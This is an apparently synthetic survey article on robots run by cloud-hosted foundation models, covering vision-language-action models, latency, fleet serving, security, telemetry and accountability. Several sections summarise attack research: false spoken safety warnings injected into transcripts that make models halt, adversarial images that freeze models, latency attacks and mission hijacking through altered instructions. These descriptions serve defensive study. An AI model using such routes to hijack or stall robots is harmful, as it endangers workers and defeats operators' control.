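# Cloud-connected robots run by foundation models: supply chains, telemetry and accountability

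## What runs a foundation-model robot, and which parties are involved

In a foundation-model robot, a large model trained on broad data controls perception, planning or movement. The model often runs on a computer outside the robot. One company may build the robot while others train the model, own the servers and install the robot on site. These systems combine two lines of engineering. Cloud robotics, named in 2010, moves part of a robot's computing, memory or learning to remote servers. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which appeared in 2023, take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions.

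### Cloud robotics

In the 1990s a laboratory at the University of Tokyo built small "remote-brain" humanoids that carried only motors and sensors, with the high-level software on a separate computer. Kuffner (2010), in *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots*, a workshop talk by a roboticist then at Google, cited those machines as a precedent and proposed that any robot could send its heavy computing to a data centre over a fast wireless network. The robot could then be cheaper and lighter and run longer on its battery. It could also upload a picture of an object and download the object's name, mass and friction, and a way to grasp it. Kuffner listed as another benefit that owners would never notice upgrades to the remote computers. The same arrangement allows the software behind a robot's behaviour to change without anyone touching the robot.

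In *Cloud Robotics and Automation*, Goldberg and Kehoe (2013) credit Kuffner with the term "cloud robotics" and describe an early working system for grasping. The robot sent a photograph to Google's object-recognition server, which returned a few candidate objects, each with a three-dimensional model and precomputed grasps. The robot compared those models with its depth sensor readings, selected a grasp, tried it, and reported the outcome so that the stored data could improve.

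*A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation* (Kehoe, Patil and colleagues, 2015) provides the definition that later work cites. It covers any robot or automation system that relies on data or code from a network to support its operation, so that not all of its sensing, computation and memory is in one standalone machine. The survey lists four benefits: large shared libraries of images, maps and movements; computing power on demand; learning pooled across many robots; and remote help from people when a robot cannot recognise something or recover from an error.

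Foundation models changed what the remote computer supplies. According to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robot learning used to train a separate control program for each robot, task and environment. Its datasets were several orders of magnitude smaller than those used for language models. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a model already trained on web images and text, then learns to produce movements by training on robot recordings. RT-2, the Google model for which the term was coined, had 55 billion parameters and ran on a cloud service that the robot queried one to three times a second. The service sent back movements, whereas in Goldberg and Kehoe's example the server offered reference material and the robot's own program picked the grasp.

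### What a vision-language-action model takes in and puts out

Kadam and Parsa write a VLA as a policy π(A | o), a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs A given an observation o. The observation consists of current images from one or more cameras, an instruction in words, and the robot's own state, such as the positions of its joints. The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions a₁, a₂, …, aₕ. Each action is a set of numbers, such as a small shift of the gripper in space and a value for how far it should open. Most VLAs use only the current observation and don't retain earlier images, so a record of what the camera showed a minute ago exists only if another part of the system saves one.

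*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages that most recent VLAs have. A vision-language model turns the images and the instruction into numerical features. A second network then starts from random noise and refines it, typically in 5 to 10 steps, into a chunk of 10 to 50 actions. The robot carries out the actions, takes new pictures and sends the next request, while the instruction stays the same for the whole task. Physical Intelligence's VLA π0 produces a new chunk about every half second and can set the robot's motion up to 50 times a second. At that rate, the robot carries out about 25 actions between one set of pictures and the next.

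A language model that only plans cannot move a robot by itself. PaLM-E, a 562-billion-parameter model from March 2023, produced a plan from sensor data, and separate software had to turn each step into motion. Many newer systems combine a planning model with one that controls movement. In Hi Robot, a high-level model writes subtasks in ordinary language and a π0 controller executes them. The design affects what an investigator can find out later. If the system writes a subtask such as "pick up the dented box", the investigator can compare it with what the arm then did. Single-network designs often have no such written step, and a list of joint movements does not include the purpose of the movements.

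The distinction between planner and VLA is also becoming less clear. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra issued gripper commands from camera images, with no task-specific training. Its average success rate across 42 simulated tasks was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for the best purpose-trained robot model in the test and 6.91% for π0.5, a successor of π0. These rates are low and come from simulation, and the paper warns about the model's delay and cost. Still, the result means that the company whose model controls a robot's movements need not be a robotics company.

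### Where such robots work in late 2026

No official count separates robots that run on foundation models from the rest. The available figures classify robots by physical type or task, so they set only an upper limit. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, put the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, the largest use. In the United States, most suppliers' income from such robots now comes through "robot as a service", in which customers pay to use the robot instead of buying it.

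Humanoids are the type of robot most closely associated with foundation models, but the federation counted only about 7,000 full-size ones sold in 2025. Its release describes them as intended for commercial and professional work beyond research and entertainment. In Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), however, its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said many did no productive work because the buyers were research institutions or companies that use them to generate training data. Carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant. Bank of America's research arm expects shipments of 90,000 in 2026.

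The humanoid count is an imperfect proxy for the number of robots run by foundation models, because a person may be steering a humanoid remotely and a plain arm on wheels may run on a VLA. Adamopoulos and colleagues name BMW, Amazon and DHL among the companies bringing robot fleets into factories and warehouses, but don't say how many of those robots use such models.

### One instruction in a warehouse

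The robot in this example is invented, but each part of its set-up has a counterpart in the literature. It has wheels, one arm and several cameras, and it works in a warehouse. The operator is the company that runs the warehouse and uses the robot. One of the operator's workers tells the robot, "Move the dented boxes to the returns shelf."

The robot's microphone is connected to a small onboard computer, and the robot maker wrote the software for both. The robot sends recorded speech to a speech-recognition service in a data centre, which returns text. A cloud company owns the servers and rents out computing power, but has no part in designing the robot's behaviour.

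The text and a few camera images then go to a planning model in the same data centre. A model provider trained and maintains this model, and can replace it with a newer version. The planner returns a list of subtasks: drive to the pallet, pick up a dented box, place it on the returns shelf. *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, by Panasonic researcher Ando, proposes a way to divide a robot's work among computers. It puts such long-range reasoning in the cloud, where an answer may take seconds or longer. Under this proposal, the cloud may suggest plans but should have no direct authority over stopping the robot.

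A VLA on a server inside the warehouse controls the robot's movement. The integrator, the firm that adapts the robot to the site, installed this server, mounted extra cameras and fine-tuned the VLA on recordings made in the aisles. The operator now owns and must maintain the server. The VLA's original weights, the numbers a model learns in training, may come from a second model provider.

Adamopoulos and colleagues give the weight, price, power draw and heat of a large graphics processor as reasons not to run the VLA on the robot. They also cite a finding that running the model on board can shorten a robot's operating time by up to 45%. A shared server can also work for many machines. In their largest experiment, four processors served up to 64 robots with eight different models and met the response deadlines for 98% of requests. Every VLA in Kadam and Parsa's comparison that came with named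 hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre processor or on cloud servers, and robot-grade computers handled only the on-board part of split systems. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a split system with a large network in the cloud and a small one on the robot that compensates for delay.

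The robot sends its latest pictures, joint positions and current subtask over the warehouse's wireless network, and the server replies with an action chunk. Ando would have the system treat this output as "a proposal, not a command". Software on the site server would check each proposal against limits on speed, force and payload, zones closed to the robot, and the distance to people. It would also discard stale proposals, for example those more than half a second old. This check is part of a research agenda for the years to 2030, and a buyer cannot assume that a robot on sale today includes it. Without it, the chunk goes directly to the robot.

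On the robot, the motor controller turns the actions into motor currents, on a time scale from microseconds to tens of milliseconds. The robot maker supplies this controller, along with the collision avoidance, force limits and emergency stop. In Ando's division of work, the robot itself keeps final control over moving and stopping so that a network fault cannot disable the brake.

Suppose the gripper slips twice on a torn box and the robot's software requests help. A remote human helper, perhaps in another country, looks at the camera images and steers the arm for half a minute. Goldberg and Kehoe described "call centers" for robots in 2013 as a future scenario. By 2026, the International Federation of Robotics was reporting that most humanoid applications remained specialised and often required people to operate the robot remotely. The helper may work for the robot maker, the operator or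 a contractor. When the last box is on the shelf, the robot reports the result to a fleet server, the computer that the robot maker uses to identify, update and monitor all robots of this type.

### Two questions about the chain

The worker's instruction passes through four computers or groups of computers and two networks before it reaches the motor, and at least five organisations are involved. The first issue to settle is security, specifically where an outsider or a supplier can change what the robot does. An attacker does not need access to the robot itself, because an altered instruction, picture, model or update reaches the motors by the same route as a genuine one, and the motor controller cannot detect that the purpose has changed.

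The other question is accountability. If the robot is placing a box on a shelf and swings it into a worker reaching for the same shelf, each party can attribute the accident to another.

| Party | Where interference could enter | What the party could argue after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Motor software, sensors, updates from the fleet server | The controller carried out the movements it received, within its limits |
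| Model provider | Training data, model weights, new versions | The output suited the pictures supplied, and the integrator had retrained the model |
| Cloud company | Servers and accounts that host the planner | It sold computing power and had no influence on the robot's behaviour |
| Integrator | Site server, cameras, fine-tuning recordings | The robot passed its acceptance tests, and the planner changed afterwards |
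| Operator | Warehouse network, staff accounts, instructions | Staff followed the manual and had no way to inspect the model |
| Remote human helper | The connection that carries pictures out and commands in | The picture arrived late, or the software had already resumed control |

All of these explanations are plausible, and several can be true of the same accident. Suppose the operator had moved the returns shelf by a metre the day before. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to a scene. The model provider could cite that evidence to blame the operator for moving the shelf, and the operator could cite it to blame the provider for selling a model that can fail when a shelf is moved.

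## Running the robot's model on remote servers

The warehouse robot reached its speech recogniser, planner and VLA over a network, an arrangement called remote model hosting. Remote hosting makes a robot depend on the network, the server and the company that controls the server. The seriousness of this dependence varies with what keeps running on the robot when the connection slows or fails.

### Three ways to divide the work

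Some robots run their whole model on board. The model family in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* includes a lightweight vision-language-action model (VLA) optimised to run on the robot's own hardware. According to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026), the family's flagship VLA can control a five-fingered hand on Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2. Google released an earlier on-device model in 2025 that needed no internet connection. The Verge's *Google DeepMind’s optimized AI model runs directly on robots* described its offline features as almost as good as those of the flagship model at the time.

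Physical Intelligence often runs its robots' models on remote servers. A blog post, *The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026), quotes a co-founder as saying that the company runs almost all its own robot evaluations, including coffee-making and laundry-folding, on a model in a distant data centre. Outside developers can now work in a similar way through a trial service that opened in October 2026, according to *physical intelligence*, a page by the investment-research company Sacra. They upload robot recordings, adapt a model on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and run the result through a hosted gateway. The same models can also run locally. Modal, a cloud company that hosts models for Physical Intelligence, describes local operation as reliable and easy to debug, but says it requires a graphics processor for every robot.

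Split inference divides the work between a slow remote model and a fast local controller. Google's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, told The Verge that the original Gemini Robotics model ran partly on the device and partly in the cloud. A robot maker can also combine separate products. Google DeepMind (2026) offers its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through a programming interface with no required hardware, so a robot with its own local VLA can send only the planning to Google. Qin and colleagues report a system in which one general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, did all the work, including issuing gripper commands. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (He, 2026) instead describes a simulated arm for which Astra chose each step and called on π0.5, another company's model, for some of the movements.

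| Arrangement | What crosses the network during a task | What the robot can still do if the connection breaks |
|---|---|---|
| All on the robot | Nothing that control requires | Continue the task |
| All remote | Pictures and joint positions go out, action chunks come back | Finish the actions it already holds |
| Split | Pictures go out, subtasks or numerical features come back | Continue the current subtask for a while |

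### What a delay does to movement

Suppose a robot carries out *f* actions a second and waits τ seconds between taking a picture and receiving the chunk of actions computed from it. The first *f* × τ actions in the chunk are meant for moments that have already passed. At 50 actions a second and a round trip of 250 milliseconds, the first 12 or 13 actions are stale (50 × 0.25 = 12.5). Anything moving at speed *v* travels *v* × τ during the wait, so a worker's hand reaching for the returns shelf at 0.5 metres a second is 12.5 centimetres from where it was when the picture was taken.

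Distance to the server often accounts for little of this delay. Modal says it adds 10 to 15 milliseconds of network overhead for Physical Intelligence, less than the 20 milliseconds each action takes at 50 actions a second. In He's measurements, a data-centre processor took 160 milliseconds to compute one π0.5 chunk, as long as eight actions take at that rate. Adamopoulos and colleagues found that a powerful server reached over Wi-Fi returned results up to three times faster than a robot-grade onboard computer, so running the model on a server can shorten the total delay.

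*Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) compared two server locations using a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot sent camera images and questions to an 11-billion-parameter model that answered in words. Answers took 1,600 milliseconds from a nearby server and 1,685 from a cloud service, a difference of 5%. The two servers also differed in hardware and software, so the 5% does not measure the effect of distance alone. Generating the text accounted for over 85% of the delay at the nearby server. A 2-billion-parameter model answered in under a second but was less accurate.

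General-purpose models are much slower. Half of He's requests to GPT-6 Astra took longer than 7.78 seconds, one in ten took longer than 13.84 seconds, and the slowest took 48.26 seconds. The simulated robot typically moved for one second between requests. At these speeds, such a model can choose the robot's next subtask, but it can't steer the robot's hand past a moving person.

A robot can keep moving while it waits for the server if it requests the next action chunk while still carrying out the current one. This asynchronous execution avoids the stop-and-go motion of the simplest scheme, in which the robot finishes a chunk, sends new pictures and stands still until the next chunk arrives. The robot never runs out of actions as long as those remaining when it sends the request last longer than the round trip. With 25 actions left at 50 a second, it has half a second, enough for a 250-millisecond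 round trip and another 250 milliseconds of jitter, the variation in delay from one message to the next.

The new chunk is still based on an old picture, so even after the robot discards the 12 or 13 stale actions, the rest are planned for where the box was. The new chunk may also conflict with the old one, for example by passing an obstacle on the other side, which makes the arm jerk at the switch. Delay compensation methods address different parts of this problem. Real-Time Action Chunking, which Physical Intelligence published in June 2025, keeps fixed the actions that the robot will have carried out before the new chunk arrives and generates the rest to fit them. Peng and colleagues describe two other methods, VLASH and A2C2. VLASH calculates where the robot will be when the new chunk starts, and A2C2 corrects an old chunk with a fresh picture. The robot can predict its own arm's movement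 from its queued commands, but it has no such information about the worker.

### CloudEdgeVLA, a model trained for delay

In Peng and colleagues' CloudEdgeVLA, the cloud model *f* receives an instruction ℓ and a picture *o* that is *k* steps old, and returns numerical features instead of actions, *h*ₜ₋ₖ = *f*(*o*ₜ₋ₖ, ℓ). A small network *g* near the robot combines these with features *z*ₜ from the current picture to produce the actions, *a*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ₋ₖ, *z*ₜ). It uses the latest cloud features it has, without waiting for new ones.

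The system learns to use old features by training on two pictures from the same recording for each example, the current one and one up to 20 steps older. It must produce the same correct action from both. The training error is (1 − λ) × *L*fresh + λ × *L*stale, where the two *L* terms measure the error with current and with old features, and λ rises during the early part of training. Features from an old picture can still help with the goal and the rough stage of the task, but not with details that change from moment to moment, such as the gripper's exact position. The cloud model therefore learns to supply mainly the goal and stage, while the local network takes the details from the current picture.

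The main test used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in four groups. Each picture reached the model after a random delay of up to a set number of steps. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four groups for CloudEdgeVLA, VLASH, and OpenVLA-OFT, the ordinary VLA from which the team built its system.

| Maximum delay in steps | OpenVLA-OFT | VLASH | CloudEdgeVLA |
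|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4–98.6% | 93.5–99.6% | 91.7–97.9% |
| 10 | 3.6–26.2% | 45.6–62.8% | 83.2–94.4% |
| 20 | 0–4.0% | 5.0–28.2% | 78.1–92.1% |
| 40 | 0% | 0–6.4% | 63.8–78.0% |

Forty steps last two seconds at 20 steps a second, the rate in He's tests on a related set of tasks. VLASH is the fairer comparison because OpenVLA-OFT was not trained for delay. Two further experiments on one task group, with delays of up to 10 steps, separate the causes. Success fell from 94.2% to 80.6% without a current picture at the robot's end. It was 84.6% with the picture but without training on old features.

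The team also had a real Franka arm put a toy bear into a box, with ten attempts per condition. In half the conditions, someone moved the target by up to 10 centimetres while the arm was reaching. With 400 milliseconds of added delay, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded nine times out of ten whether or not the target moved, while VLASH succeeded six times with a still target and three times with a moved one. With a full second of added delay, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded eight times with a still target and seven with a moved one, and VLASH failed every time. The test was small, so a single attempt changes a success rate by ten percentage points. The delay was artificial, and the "local" part ran on a workstation with a desktop graphics processor, which few robots could carry.

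In this design, the cloud model sends only rows of numbers, so an investigator has no written subtasks to read. If someone altered the numbers in transit, a person inspecting the traffic would see nothing odd.

### One server for many robots

A graphics processor works more efficiently when it handles several requests at once, as a batch, but every robot in the batch waits longer. In He's measurements, one π0.5 request took 160 milliseconds, a batch of eight took 249 milliseconds and a batch of 64 took just over a second. The batch of 64 produced about ten times as many chunks of actions per second as single requests did, but each chunk took more than six times as long to arrive. The number of robots a processor can serve therefore depends on how long they can wait. When a chunk was due every quarter of a second, one processor could serve only one robot if that robot was to lack a ready action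 no more than 1% of the time. It could serve eight robots when chunks were due every half second, and all 32 in the test when they were due every second. These figures assume no network delay.

Better scheduling lets one processor serve more robots. Robion, the system by Adamopoulos and colleagues, runs the image-and-language stage for some robots alongside the action stage for others, and gives priority to the request with the least time left. *MotionServe* (2026) also coordinates when each robot takes its pictures, so that requests arrive together while the robots still have actions left to carry out. It stores each robot's specialised model as a small add-on to one shared model, so requests for different tasks can share a batch. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) compares three schedulers by how many π0.5 robots one processor can serve within set limits on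 delay and reliability. It reports 24 robots for its own system, XINFER, 19 for Robion and 15 for vLLM-Omni, a general-purpose serving program.

Planners face a different limit, the server's memory. A planner like the one in He's tests processes a growing history of pictures and results at every step, and the server keeps its earlier calculations in memory for reuse. When too many robots share the server, one robot's history pushes out another's and the server has to recalculate both. With a smaller open model standing in for GPT-6 Astra, He's server completed about 2.4 requests a second in total for 20 simulated robots, but only 0.6 for 32. Capping the number of tasks in progress brought the rate back to about 2.25. The slowdown in this experiment occurred without an attacker. A robot in one building can become slow because another customer's robots are busy, and its own records may contain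 only the late reply.

### Traffic and hosts

A connection between a robot and its model needs several protections. Without encryption, anyone with access to the network can read the camera images and instructions. If the robot does not verify the server's identity and the integrity of each message, an outsider can pose as the server or change an action chunk in transit. The robot must also check that each chunk is recent, because a genuine chunk from ten minutes ago can be dangerous now. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots run by language models, assumes an attacker who can replay old permissions, present a valid permission to the wrong robot and alter any field without a digital signature. Ordinary secure web connections provide most of these protections if the robot maker sets them up correctly.

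Researchers have paid little attention to this part of the system. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks up to August 2026. Half involved cameras and other sensors, while the survey lists networks and message-passing software as sparsely studied. The survey cautions that the number of papers measures research interest and does not measure how often real attackers use a route.

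Encryption protects data only as far as the server. An attacker who controls the host, or an employee who misuses access to it, can see the robot's pictures and return any action chunk under the server's genuine identity. A host can also cause harm without its operator's knowledge if someone altered the model's weights before they arrived. Supporting services matter as much as the main model. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) names a compromised cloud speech-recognition service as the most scalable route for the attack it describes, because one service can send false transcripts to a whole fleet without any robot or planner being compromised.

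### Denial of service

Denial of service means making a system unavailable to its users. Attackers can make a hosted robot model unavailable by jamming the wireless link or flooding the server with traffic, and operators can counter floods with filters and rate limits. A latency attack requires neither jamming nor flooding. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one request of ordinary size and appearance can make a model do far more work than usual. It cites a report of a single harmless-looking prompt that led a reasoning model to generate tens of thousands of tokens. Since the final answer may be correct, a monitor that checks only answers can miss the attack.

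According to Gu and colleagues, whether a slower model makes a robot fail depends on the spare time before the deadline, existing time limits, whether delays pile up in a queue, which other users share the processor, and what the system does with a late result. A robot that needs a chunk every quarter of a second has almost no spare time, and on a shared server a slowdown also affects other users. The survey recommends limiting the work that enters computationally heavy stages. A limit on a stage's output is weaker because it applies only after the processor has done the work. One limit on incoming work is He's cap on tasks in progress, although its purpose was to manage ordinary load.

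### Inputs that make a model halt

An attacker can also stop a robot without attacking the server, by giving the model a reason to stop. Steinberg and Gal simulated a home robot that received a picture of a room, a task and a transcript of nearby speech, and had to choose among 25 functions. They inserted short false safety warnings into the transcript. With three different warnings drawn from the six most effective, Gemini-3-Flash chose to stop in 98.3% of trials. It chose to stop in 74.2% of trials with one warning, and in 80.0% when that warning appeared three times. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency.

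The 98.3% figure is the highest of the rates for four models, all older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and no physical robot was involved. The paper's introduction links the figure to longer conversations, but in its results the rate for those peaks at 87.0%. Across all 15 phrases and all the defences in the study, a single warning stopped Gemini-3-Flash in roughly 4 to 10% of trials, depending on how the speech reached the model.

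One defence, an instruction to distrust all audio, reduced the average rate of stops with the strongest phrases from 67.6% to 11.7%, but it also left every model responding to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One model, Qwen3-VL-32B, rarely stopped outright but failed to continue its task in 98% of trials, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings. A transcript does not show whether a colleague or a hidden loudspeaker produced the words. Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend verifying the speaker before the text reaches the model, and having equipment outside the model handle critical stops.

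Specially altered images can have a similar effect. *FreezeVLA* (2025) used them to make VLAs stop acting and ignore later instructions, with an average success rate of 76.2% across three models and four sets of tasks. Running the model on the robot would not prevent either attack, since both enter through the robot's microphone or camera. With remote hosting, an attacker could also insert the false input at a service that many robots share.

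### Leaked training data and silent changes

VLALeaks, a study cited by Liu and colleagues, found that robot models may reveal whether a particular recording was in their training data. In the warehouse, the integrator's recordings show the aisles, the stock and perhaps the staff. Remote hosting keeps the weights out of customers' hands, but every customer can query the model, and tests for whether a recording was used in training generally compare the model's behaviour on training recordings with its behaviour on others. A customer who shares an adapted model with competitors takes a greater risk than one who has a separate copy.

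The provider can also change the model without telling anyone. The unnoticed upgrades that Kuffner welcomed are a hazard for a robot that has passed a safety test. A new planner might apply the word "dented" to more boxes, break a task into different steps or take a second longer to reply, and the integrator's acceptance tests would not cover these changes because they were run on the old version. After an accident, the old version may no longer be available to rerun. An operator can ask for a fixed version number, notice of changes, and time to repeat the tests before a switch. Ando proposes regression tests for every model update, which repeat earlier tasks to check that what used to work still does.

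### Outage and withdrawal

A robot fails when its model becomes unavailable, whether the cause is an attack, a broken cable or an unpaid bill. A robot with enough queued actions may not need to pause during a half-second interruption, but it needs a plan for longer ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a long disconnection can make even CloudEdgeVLA's general task features useless and that real robots still need timestamps on the features and a local fallback.

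Stopping isn't always a safe fallback when a robot loses its connection to the server. An arm may be holding a heavy box above someone, a wheeled robot may be blocking an exit, and a humanoid has to keep its balance. A remote human helper can't take over if the helper's connection has failed too. The robot therefore needs a few skills that work without a connection, such as lowering a load, moving out of the way and standing still without falling.

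A robot that relies on remote servers can stop working permanently when the service ends. Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost $799, relied on cloud servers for its conversations. In December 2024 its maker, the American company Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round failed, and told owners that the robots would soon stop working, even though nothing inside them had broken. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run a replacement server on their own computers.

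An industrial customer could face the same problem. In the service that Sacra describes, the customer contributes the robot recordings but reaches the adapted model through the provider's gateway. If the gateway shut down, the customer would lose access to the adapted model unless the contract allowed it to take the weights. A robot with its model on board avoids this and keeps working as long as its hardware does, though without updates.

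### Local limits and what they miss

The main response to these risks is to give the remote model no final authority over movement. Ando's Action Proposal Contract specifies what the model's output should contain so that software can check it before the robot acts. Each proposal includes the intended task, a tested skill such as a particular version of a grasp, the target state and the conditions that must hold first. It also includes the movement limits and expiry time from the warehouse example, the system's confidence in what it has perceived, and whether the robot may act at once or needs a person's approval. Finally, it contains a fallback in case the check fails and an identifier that links the proposal to the model version and the logs.

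Such a check would reject an altered chunk that moves the arm too fast, and a replayed chunk that has expired. Ando assigns approval to the edge layer, which in the warehouse is the site server. The VLA runs there too, so an intruder who took over that server could control both the proposals and the check. The robot's internal force and speed limits and its emergency stop therefore have to work even when every message from the server is false. They also have to be fast, because a safety check that takes too long can make a correct decision useless when milliseconds count, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*.

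Limits on how a robot moves do not control which task it carries out. If someone changes the instruction, the robot can take the dented boxes to the dispatch bay while every movement stays slow, gentle and clear of people. *AuthGuard-R* calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking". Its design assumes that the attacker fully controls the planner, and uses a separate gate to check actions against what the operator has authorised. This protection works only while the operator's signing key, the gate, its clock and the robot's low-level controller remain secure. It also requires someone to state in advance what the robot may do, which is harder for a robot marketed as able to accept any instruction.

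Checks on single actions can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Liu and colleagues describe how a small error changes the next picture, which changes the next action, so that the deviation grows over a long task. Each movement may be within its limits while the stack of boxes becomes less stable. A limit on force also treats a sealed carton and an open container of acid the same way, unless another part of the system has recognised the acid. Limits on movement don't help against false warnings, because a robot that stands still complies with every such limit.

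Ando considers the existing standards for industrial, collaborative and mobile robots essential but incomplete. They do not settle how to handle actions that are dangerous because of their meaning, ambiguous instructions, or permissions that depend on who is speaking. They also do not settle how a company should show that a robot is still safe after its model changes.

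## What robots send back, and who receives it

Telemetry is the data that a robot sends back about its state, surroundings or use. Even a robot that runs its whole model on board may send telemetry to its maker all day. Repair staff, safety engineers and the people who train the next model need this data, though the robot doesn't need it for its next movement. The servers that receive it can often send updates and commands back.

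### Four kinds of telemetry

| Kind | Why a maker wants it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Machine state: battery charge, joint positions, motor temperatures | To spot a worn motor or weak battery before it fails | When people work, sleep or go out, and how busy a plant is |
| Logs and crash reports: software events, errors and the sensor readings around them | To find out why a robot fell, hit something or lost its way | Accidents and near misses, and whatever the sensors picked up at the time |
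| Maps, images and sound | To correct errors of perception and train new models | Floor plans, faces, conversations, stock and production methods |
| Recordings of remote human operators at work | To learn from a person doing the task, and to check that person's work | Everything the operator saw and heard, and the operator's own speed and mistakes |

A single reading of machine state, such as battery level, is nearly harmless, but a year of readings could show that a household's robot cleans at half past eight on weekdays and stands idle for most of August. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from CIIRC, a robotics institute in Prague, warns that long-term records of motor states and movement can reveal routines and, indirectly, the layout of rooms.

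Logs often contain images and sound as well. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, last updated in January 2026, covers a four-legged robot that many companies use for inspections. Spot's "performance metrics" record falls, collisions and distance walked, but no images or sound. Its "service logs" hold raw sensor data and details of how the robot interpreted the data, and may include images and sound unless the owner has switched off image logging.

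The kinds of data also differ enormously in volume. A robot that reports its state every 300 seconds sends 288 reports a day, or about 1.3 megabytes if each report is 4.6 kilobytes. One camera streaming at 5 megabits a second for eight hours produces 18 gigabytes, more than 13,000 times as much.

An owner who cannot read a robot's encrypted traffic can still learn something from its volume. A few megabytes a day is too little for continuous video but enough for occasional photographs or written transcripts, since a minute of speech takes only about a kilobyte as text.

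Some robots are equipped to send far more. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Figure 03, a humanoid from the American company Figure, has a 10-gigabit-per-second wireless link for sending data to train the fleet. At full speed, the link would send the camera's 18 gigabytes in less than 15 seconds.

### What the Unitree G1 study captured

The most detailed public evidence about a humanoid's telemetry concerns the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes how researchers took apart their own G1, copied its files and watched its software run. The robot encrypted its connections to outside servers, but the researchers had already gained access to its computer, so they could record each message just before the software encrypted it.

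The ten-minute recording was made on 9 September 2025. It contained structured messages of about 4.5 kilobytes, which the robot was set to send every 300 seconds. They listed battery voltages, charge and temperatures, the robot's tilt and heading, and the position and temperature of its joints. They also listed which programs were running and how much memory and processing power these used. The published sample contains no picture, sound or map.

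The messages went to a server that Mayoral-Vilches locates in China. The robot's update software kept a connection to a second server, also in China, according to the study. Both connections opened within five seconds of start-up and resumed after any interruption. The researchers found no privacy policy, request for consent or way to opt out, and no light or sound to show that the robot was recording or transmitting. If someone stopped the reporting program, another program restarted it.

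One set of figures in the study is wrong or misleading. Mayoral-Vilches gives the rate of transmission to the main server as 1.03 megabits a second and infers that remote staff could watch the robot almost in real time. But the same passage gives the total sent to that server in ten minutes as 187,378 bytes, or about 2.5 kilobits a second, some 400 times less. The higher figure may be the speed of short bursts, which networking tools report as a "delivery rate". At the lower rate, the connection could not have carried a usable video stream. The periodic reports account for only part of the traffic, because even three of them total less than 14 kilobytes. The rest could be connection overhead or other messages.

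### What the G1 could have sent

The G1 has a depth camera, microphones, a laser scanner that maps its surroundings, and satellite positioning. Mayoral-Vilches counted more than 40 data streams passing between programs inside the robot, including sound, video and maps. The software also included a component for streaming video to a cloud service. The study's abstract describes the robot as transmitting "audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data" to external servers, but the captured messages show only actuator data and the robot's orientation.

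Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) are more careful on this point in *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper from the same month. They acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that the sound, video and mapping channels were used for surveillance, but argue that they could be. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) was similarly cautious, reporting that the telemetry "could potentially include" such data.

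Two other routes deserve more attention than the state reports. The robot's chat program kept a separate connection to a third server, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think it could carry transcripts of conversations. The program did not check that server's identity, so an impostor could have received any transcripts it sent. The streams inside the robot lacked encryption, and the researchers found that a listener on the same local network could pick up sound, video and maps from them. A neighbour or colleague could therefore receive this data without the maker's involvement.

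Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a company that sells robot security, and both papers recommend AI security agents of the kind it develops. That commercial interest is a reason to separate the measurements from phrases such as "trojan horse". But the study also gives the G1's security a B+ and calls its design probably the most elaborate seen in a commercial robot.

Unitree replied on 29 September 2025. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said its robots work offline by default and customers must set up and authorise any internet connection. A connected robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree said it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

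Both sides agree that a connected G1 reports on its condition, but they disagree about where the reports go and whether the owner has agreed to them. Mayoral-Vilches found settings in the robot that list one server for China and another as the worldwide default. This fits Unitree's account, although a server's name doesn't prove its location. Humanoid Guide said in *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* that it knew of no independent audit that had resolved the dispute. CIIRC notes that nobody has repeated the measurements at scale across the robot's software versions.

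### How field data becomes training data

Robots at work supply training recordings of situations that researchers would not think to stage in a laboratory. Built In's *Figure AI* describes a cycle at Figure in which the model runs a fleet of robots, the robots send back terabytes of data, and the company retrains the model on that data.

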